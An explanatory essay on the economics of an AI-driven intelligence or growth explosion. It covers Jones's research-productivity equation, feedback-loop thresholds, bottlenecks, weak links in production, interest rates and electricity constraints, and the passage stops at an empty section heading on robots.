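In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A becomes infinite in finite time only if r is above 1, and mathematics alone cannot determine the value of r for actual research. Each advance can make the next one easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up one of the easier discoveries. Economists have weighed these two effects since the 1990s, mostly with a single equation, and they now apply it to AI systems that help build better AI.

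### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by only 41%.

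The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, doubling the level of technology would double the yearly advance, so the growth rate would stay the same. If β is above zero, the yearly advance would less than double.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers is fixed. Suppose β is 1 and growth starts at 4% a year. Growth falls to 2% when technology has doubled and to 1% when it has quadrupled. Technology never stops improving, but the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 50 and the third 100.

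Technology grows at a constant rate only if the research workforce keeps expanding. Its growth rate is then λ/β times that of the workforce, so if λ/β is 0.5 and the workforce grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 2%. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because of better education and a rising share of effort going to research. Neither can rise forever, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

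There is good evidence that β is above zero in most fields. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.

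### When AI supplies the researchers

AI could change this result without making ideas any easier to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that better technology lets proportionally more of them run on the same chips. L is then Z × A, where Z is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ Z^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent r is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is greater than β. Research can then keep speeding itself up even as ideas get harder to find, because the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the difficulty. The table shows how the growth rate changes by the time A has risen tenfold, if λ is 0.6 and computing power is fixed.

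| β | Fixed number of human researchers | AI researchers on fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Growth rate halves | Growth rate doubles |
| 0.6 | Falls to a quarter | Stays the same |
| 0.9 | Falls to an eighth | Halves |

So full automation does not guarantee an explosion. In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an explosion.

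Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio from past data. If growth has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates for software. The central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include values above and below 1. It attributes a range of 1 to 4 to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

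These estimates are less independent than they look. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that work on AI and growth almost always uses Jones's type of model. If that model is wrong in a way that matters only once AI does the research, all the estimates will share the mistake.

### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so a separate question is how much each improvement in AI helps research now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with two loops, separating the algorithms that go into an AI system from what the finished system can do. In the first loop, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms.

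The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 2% more capable AI raises the yearly advance in algorithms by 0.5%, that loop has a strength of 0.5. Progress speeds itself up if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, even with no extra people or chips. If the only other loop has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. Raising the algorithm loop to 0.7 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

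To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** They assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled, which gives a value of 1.
- **The response of AI capability to better algorithms.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5.
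- **The response of research to AI capability.** They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

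To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

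The paper argues that the true figure is probably below 9%, because the fourfold estimate is very likely too high and faster staff do not speed up research in proportion. Research also needs computing power for experiments. But the paper also suggests that later points help researchers more than earlier ones, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the effect of the latest point.

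The 15% threshold is about as uncertain as the 9% they compare it with. Their calibration assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one estimate they cite is ten times. If research inputs still only tripled, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Inputs may also be growing faster now than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The comparison is best read as weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period.

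### The parts of research that do not speed up

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it because part of the work doesn't keep up. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that how much AI can accelerate a field depends on these bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI performs, and how productive it is at them.

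Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. The possible improvement within a single process can also be small. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its output. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in running existing models more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model. AI could therefore become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work.

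Tadepalli objects that the basic version of Jones's model lets many weak researchers substitute for one excellent one. In that model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

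A self-sustaining explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of computing power has to cover more tasks, so there is less for each. Each condition has a ratio like λ/β, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both ratios are above 1.

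Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. He combines the horizon with data on how long tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that METR's tasks are representative of AI research.

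His central estimates of the two ratios are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though he warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust result. If he is right, the widely reported growth in the length of tasks AI can do is less informative about an explosion than the cost of getting a fixed amount of work out of it. He leaves out the computing power needed to train models and run experiments. A shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both ratios were high enough.

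Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI has fed back into research while people still did most of it. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process leads if past rates of improvement continue and AI takes over nearly everything. Tadepalli's results may look more favourable to an explosion, but both could be right, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself today could become strong enough later.

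### Whether ever more researchers can work at once

All the models so far assume that more researchers always help. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more can speed it up without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers would double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

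Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Research effort counts only up to the amount that people and machines can usefully divide up and recombine. He calls the means of raising this ceiling "parallelization technology", which includes simulators that let a factory test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

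What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, it never gets in the way, and the older models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

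If the ceiling did not rise at all, research would be back to Jones's case of a fixed workforce, and growth would slow down.

The order of steps in experiments and the need for coordination both limit how fast AI research can go. Each stage of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single run finish sooner. This is one reason to expect the minimum generation time that Ord describes. Coordination matters because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

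Trammell himself makes some of the replies to this argument. AI researchers should be far easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training. He expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. AI systems can also grow in intelligence as well as number, and a smarter researcher might need fewer experiments. AI researchers will presumably not leave to found rival companies, either. Copies of today's models share the same biases, which limits what a large team of them can add, but developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

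These replies work better against the coordination limit than against the need to do experiments in sequence. Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for a training run to finish, unless they can predict its result. But Trammell does not show that the ceiling is low. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and he regards the ceiling as another unmeasured quantity.

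That number is hard to estimate from past data. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than the difficulty of dividing up their work, so historical growth rates are weak evidence about a ceiling that research rarely reached. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast it rises.

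### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects a demanding version of the singularity, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which its leading defenders have not supplied. He does not claim that this outcome is impossible.

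His example is Bostrom, who derived hyperbolic growth partly from Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, which would mean that each improvement made the next one easier. But the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously, so improvements became harder. This objection to Bostrom's derivation is sound, but it does not affect the newer estimates of λ/β, which include the growth in research effort.

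The first of Thorstad's obstacles is that ideas get harder to find. He argues that AI cannot escape this because the difficulty comes from the problems, not from whoever works on them, and that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds. That is true, but the AI workforce also grows over many rounds. In Jones's equation both effects compound, and the result depends on whether λ is greater than β. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the singularity already build diminishing returns into their models.

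He also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow progress. Some parts of hardware production, such as mining and building factories, will be hard to make thousands of times faster, and physical limits on chips and energy will eventually close off other routes. Like the S-curve argument, these are good reasons to expect a ceiling but do not show how high it is. Slow hardware also does not rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Tadepalli models this kind of explosion with computing power held fixed, because he thinks it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on such short timescales.

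Thorstad's most distinctive objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. On this view, intelligence could grow exponentially only if its inputs grew faster than exponentially.

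Part of this depends on the choice of measure, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is a plausible candidate, but it does not settle the matter because computing power and research staff have also grown exponentially over the same period. The loop needs each improvement to produce enough extra research, which can happen even if intelligence rises only slowly on some other scale.

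*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply that Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and is less exposed to objections like Thorstad's. This is probably the best answer to him, but it concedes part of his case, because his objections gain force as AI has to go further beyond human ability and the loop has to continue through more rounds of improvement. They have less force against the prediction of a tenfold acceleration over a few years than against the prediction of a machine that surpasses people as far as people surpass mice.

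### What AI companies report

AI companies have the best data on this, but most of what they publish is self-reported and hard to check. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They did not publish the list or the individual ratings, and Anthropic's own models helped produce the ratings.

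Cunningham and colleagues collect further claims. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In tests of research decisions, it found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made a better choice than the company's researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months.

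Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below Anthropic's fourfold estimate. The companies report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

The share of work that AI leads can rise rapidly while the pace of research increases only modestly. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. Lines of code can similarly mislead, because engineers who write code eight times as fast may still have to wait for experiments, and some of the extra code may be of little use. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI shows that the company thinks AI coding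 tools are worth far more computing power than before, but not how much extra progress they produce.

A clear acceleration would not prove that the loop had become self-sustaining either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number used in the study of epidemics to compare how much each improvement in AI adds to later research with how much harder research becomes as AI advances. If the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. In the paper's basic model, a company can make faster progress by doubling its staff or computing power without changing this number. A self-amplifying process can also start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

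One company's figures may not be enough to detect the change, because companies learn from one another. Suppose that each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

### How long an acceleration could last

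Burtsev's model also implies limits on how fast and how long such a process can run. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each generation of AI takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however much money the developers spend. As an approach to AI nears its limits, research gets harder and the reproduction number falls below 1 again. A new approach could restart the process, but the model does not guarantee that anyone will find one in time.

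Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about elasticities, which can change as AI improves, so a total above 1 today may not stay above 1. For research to keep accelerating, a society would have to keep finding new approaches before the old ones ran out and keep removing each new bottleneck.

If the loop were below the threshold, technology would still advance from a much higher level than today's, but at a falling percentage rate unless the supply of researchers or computing power kept growing. Growth in computing power could sustain progress as growth in the human workforce has until now, if the economy can pay for it.

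## What the rest of the economy must supply

Even if research speeds itself up, most people benefit only once its results become goods and services, which somebody has to build, deliver and pay for. Making software engineers ten times as productive does not by itself produce more houses. How much one sector's growth can raise output across the economy depends largely on how easily people and firms can substitute the goods and services that have become cheaper for those that have not.

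### The arithmetic of weak links

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs shifts towards the cheaper one when their relative price changes by 1%. It is high for two brands of petrol and close to zero for engines and tyres.

Suppose an economy consists of thinking and lifting, each with half of spending. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂), where X₁ is the amount of thinking and X₂ the amount of lifting. Both start at 1, so Y is 1. If the amount of thinking becomes infinite, the first term disappears and Y rises only to 1/0.5, or 2. If the thinkers then took up lifting and were equally good at it, X₂ would double and output would rise to 4, but no further.

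The table shows how much total output rises, before anyone changes jobs, at different elasticities.

| Thinking multiplied by | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Infinity | 1.35 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

There is a cap only if the elasticity is below 1. The columns differ little in the first row, so an economist who has seen only modest changes in productivity will struggle to tell which column describes the real economy.

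Economists call the tasks that hold output back weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much they limit the gains from automation in the United States. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of output and becomes infinitely productive, output is multiplied by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so making all the tasks it performs infinitely productive would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

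One estimate puts cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, at a third of output. Making that work infinitely productive would raise total output by a little under a fifth if the elasticity of substitution were 0.3, and by half if it were 0.5. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is what firms pay for computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than firms' use of it grew. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are also below 1, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating.

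*From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, makes a rougher calculation. It puts manufacturing, law and banking at about a fifth of the American and British economies and concludes that doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20%. That holds only if buyers want twice as much from those sectors at unchanged prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 11%. On the other hand, the article assumes that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality, and over several decades that assumption affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

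### When automation gives steady growth and when it gives an explosion

These calculations assume a fixed set of automated tasks, whereas Aghion, Jones and Jones let the set grow in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of sectors with fast progress to become cheap and take a falling share of spending, as farming has. Slow sectors then make up a growing share of the economy and lower its growth rate. Automation counteracts this by moving tasks from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to capital, which the economy can keep accumulating.

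The two forces balance, and growth settles at a steady exponential rate, if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet in the model's main example capital receives only about a third of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Nearly complete automation can therefore occur with growth no faster than the twentieth century's.

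Under complete automation, by contrast, capital is the only input to production, and part of output becomes new capital. If each unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year, a fifth of output is reinvested, and technology improves by 2% a year, then growth, ignoring wear and tear, is 2% plus 0.2 × 0.3, or 8%. Technology doubles in 35 years, which raises growth to 14%, and doubles again by year 70, which raises it to 26%. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. If AI also does all the research, and ideas do not get harder to find too quickly, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which they call a Type II explosion.

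With an elasticity of exactly 1, a Type II explosion can happen without complete automation. In one of their examples, AI performs half of the tasks in production and half in research, and doubling the stock of knowledge raises yearly discoveries by about 41%. Output still becomes infinite in finite time if 1% more knowledge raises output by more than 0.5%.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which AI workers produce goods and help with research, and part of the extra output is spent on chips to run more AI workers. They calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% is enough to double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods, because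 hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13% depends on an elasticity of 1. They believe that bottlenecks are important and that, with an elasticity below 1, adding large numbers of AI workers would help less and less. Automating new tasks quickly enough could make up for this. So the low threshold mostly shows how much the choice of elasticity matters.

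An elasticity above 1 would be even stranger. In research, it would mean capital could replace scientists without any new automation, and accumulating equipment alone would have been enough to cause an explosion. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to assume a value below 1.

They apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. Suppose an AI improves itself until it is infinitely good at cognitive tasks. If production also needs physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. The larger effect would come from inventions that make physical work more productive, but some physical processes have limits that no inventor can remove. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient.

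Aghion and colleagues also describe an explosion that undermines itself. Suppose machines do one step of each invention and people do another. If machines become so fast that a rival's product replaces each new one almost at once, nobody earns anything from the human step, so people stop doing it and growth tapers off.

### How long the weak links could hold

Jones and Tonetti's newer model lets machines and people improve at different rates, which they estimate from American data. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Without new automation after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity (output from given amounts of capital and labour) up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimates depend on the share of tasks that machines do, which the paper puts at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti got these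 shares from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call the measurement "heroic".

They then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Growth in the second simulation starts at 4.2% a year, about double the actual American rate, so it describes a break from the historical pattern that has not yet shown up in output.

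The long-run result depends on the last few tasks:

- **Machines eventually do everything.** Growth explodes.
- **People keep a fixed share of tasks for good.** Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If this share were 5%, automating the rest would multiply output by about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would then sink to the rate at which people get better at what remains, which they set at 0.5% a year.
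- **People's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** Growth may explode or settle at a constant rate, depending on the strength of the feedback from output to ideas to further automation.

In the first simulation, growth looks the same in all three futures for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth rate during that time which one they were in.

The third case could give steady growth indefinitely, but only if the population also kept growing. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate. Their historical estimate of Φ is 0.95, so if the population grew at 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow at 19% a year. It would grow at 9% if Φ were 0.9, and at 1% if Φ were 0.5. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero, and the United Nations expects world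 population to peak this century.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees and notes that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers sooner, because an AI that can only write software could still help someone break into the financial system.

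AI researchers and company heads tend to expect far more growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of their disagreement with economists to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Jones and Tonetti's paper partly supports this criticism. In their model, changing only how fast machines improve moves the outcome from a barely visible acceleration to infinite income within 35 years, and the historical record cannot establish that AI will improve at the historical rate. Weak links slow an explosion in the model, but they prevent it only if some tasks can never be automated.

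### Nordhaus's tests

If an explosion were coming, some economic statistics should change before growth became extreme. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for these changes in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

He first simulated a singularity. In the simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% when capital's share of income passes about 80%, so he can look for a capital share that high as a marker.

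One test concerned what consumers buy. Fast progress in some industries would raise overall growth if people spent a rising share of their money on products whose prices were falling. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending shifted slightly away from such products, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year. The other six tests concerned production.

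| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth that rises | 1890–2014 | Negative: a peak in the 1950s, and 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| A rising share of income for capital | 1948–2015 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital that grows ever faster relative to output | Since 1960 | Negative: a slowly falling ratio |
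| A rising share of information technology in all capital | 1960–2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden progress, visible as faster productivity growth outside information technology | Up to 2014 | Negative |

The sixth test answers the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of digital products. If computers were improving other industries faster than the statistics on computers showed, productivity in those industries should have accelerated, but it generally did not.

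Nordhaus's dates are less reliable than his conclusions about the period he studied. He extended past trends at a constant rate, but his model implies that they should speed up as the singularity approaches, so 2100 may be too late a date even if the model is right. The slow rise in capital's share also has other possible causes, including housing and measurement error. His data also end before the current generation of AI.

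Nordhaus published the final article in 2021, and figures from Jones and Tonetti allow a rough update of two of its tests. Capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace would reach 80% around 2120. The income share of computers fell, which is evidence against an approaching singularity, although neither trend is much evidence about AI that firms have only just begun to use.

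### Whether computing takes over or shrinks

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues that much depends on how demand for computing responds to its price. Total spending on computing rises if a 1% fall in price leads people to buy more than 1% more of it, and falls if the increase is smaller than 1%. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with a new introduction on the AI boom.

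A small difference in elasticity has a large effect after many price cuts. Suppose people spend $100 on computing and its price halves ten times. With an elasticity of 1.2, spending rises to about $400, and after ten more halvings to $1,600. With an elasticity of 0.8, it falls to $25 and then to about $6. Computing gradually comes to dominate the economy in the first case and shrinks to a trivial share in the second. The share stays constant only if the elasticity is exactly 1, which is why this condition is a knife-edge.

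Quiggin notes that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, with the share of information technology broadly constant. He thinks superintelligent agents would push it well above 1 if they became real. Without them, AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. Society would still gain a great deal, but investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In November 2026 he found this second outcome slightly more plausible, citing signs that spending on AI use had flattened, but he added that nobody can be sure.

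Computing would remain important even if its share of output shrank. Farming is a tiny part of rich economies because it became so productive, and they would still collapse without it. But a sector with a tiny share of output can no longer add much to growth, however fast it improves.

Quiggin's 2005 review gives an everyday example of uneven progress. He waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. Yet he could download shelves of text in minutes. Similar gaps can appear within a single company. At Anthropic, for example, progress has sped up far less than code output.

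### Who would do the saving

An economy that grows very fast must also build data centres, robots and factories very fast, and its people cannot consume the output that goes into them. Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that its capital is worth two and a half years of output. If that ratio of capital to output held, growing at 20% a year would require investing 62.5% of output, because the country would have to replace the 5% of its capital that wears out and add another 20%. If it still invested only 20% of output, each dollar of capital would have to produce about three times as much as it does now.

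People who expect to be much richer soon will save more only if the return is high. Economists express this with the formula r = ρ + γg, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1.5, the interest rate is 4% when growth is 2%, and 31% when growth is 20%.

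At a discount rate of 4%, a promise of $100 in ten years is worth $68 today, but at 31% it is worth less than $7. At the higher rate, a project with a steady income would have to earn back its cost in little more than three years, which few railways or power stations do. A power shortage could raise a station's return to 31%, but expensive power would then hold back everything that uses it. Growth of 20% can therefore pay for itself only if new capital is far more productive than most capital is today.

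The formula also gives a rough estimate of the growth investors expect. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5% a year. With the same impatience and γ, that yield implies consumption growth of 1% a year. The Korea Times article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted US growth of 10–15%, which would imply interest rates of about 16% to 23.5%.

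Bond prices are imperfect evidence. People who fear a financial crash or losing their jobs save more, which pushes interest rates down even if average growth is high. Investors may also be wrong, or may expect the gains from fast growth to go to other people. Still, those who lend for thirty years do not appear to expect explosive growth within that time.

Investors in AI have made a much bolder bet. The Korea Times article puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The two groups need not disagree, because an AI company can expect high returns even in an economy that grows at 2% if it takes business from other companies. The Korea Times article also reports that investment as a share of output is flat or falling in the United States and Britain, so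 the AI boom has not been part of a general rise in investment there. If investors in general came to expect growth of 20%, long-term interest rates should rise steeply before that growth arrived.

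## Energy, heat, materials and space

Even with willing investors, fast growth requires power stations, chips and metals. These are scarce today, but a few years of building could end the shortages. Other limits, such as the heat the Earth can shed and the speed of light, are permanent, but growth would reach them much later.

### Electricity and chips today

The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts. Humanity uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20,000 gigawatts, so data centres account for less than 0.3% of the total.

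AI companies are therefore short of equipment and grid connections more than of energy itself. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Connecting to the grid is slow, and some communities resist new data centres. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for the grid, but only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. To supply a data centre reliably, an on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the centre's demand. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

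Lead times matter more the faster an economy grows. A high-voltage line or a chip factory usually takes several years to plan and build. If it takes four, an economy growing at 2% a year has to start building today for demand 8% above the current level, while one growing at 30% has to build for nearly three times current demand. If the fast growth doesn't happen, investors will own more than twice the capacity needed.

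These bottlenecks are already slowing AI down. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but this helps less than one might expect because people are generating more video and running more AI agents, tasks that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

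### Robots that build robots

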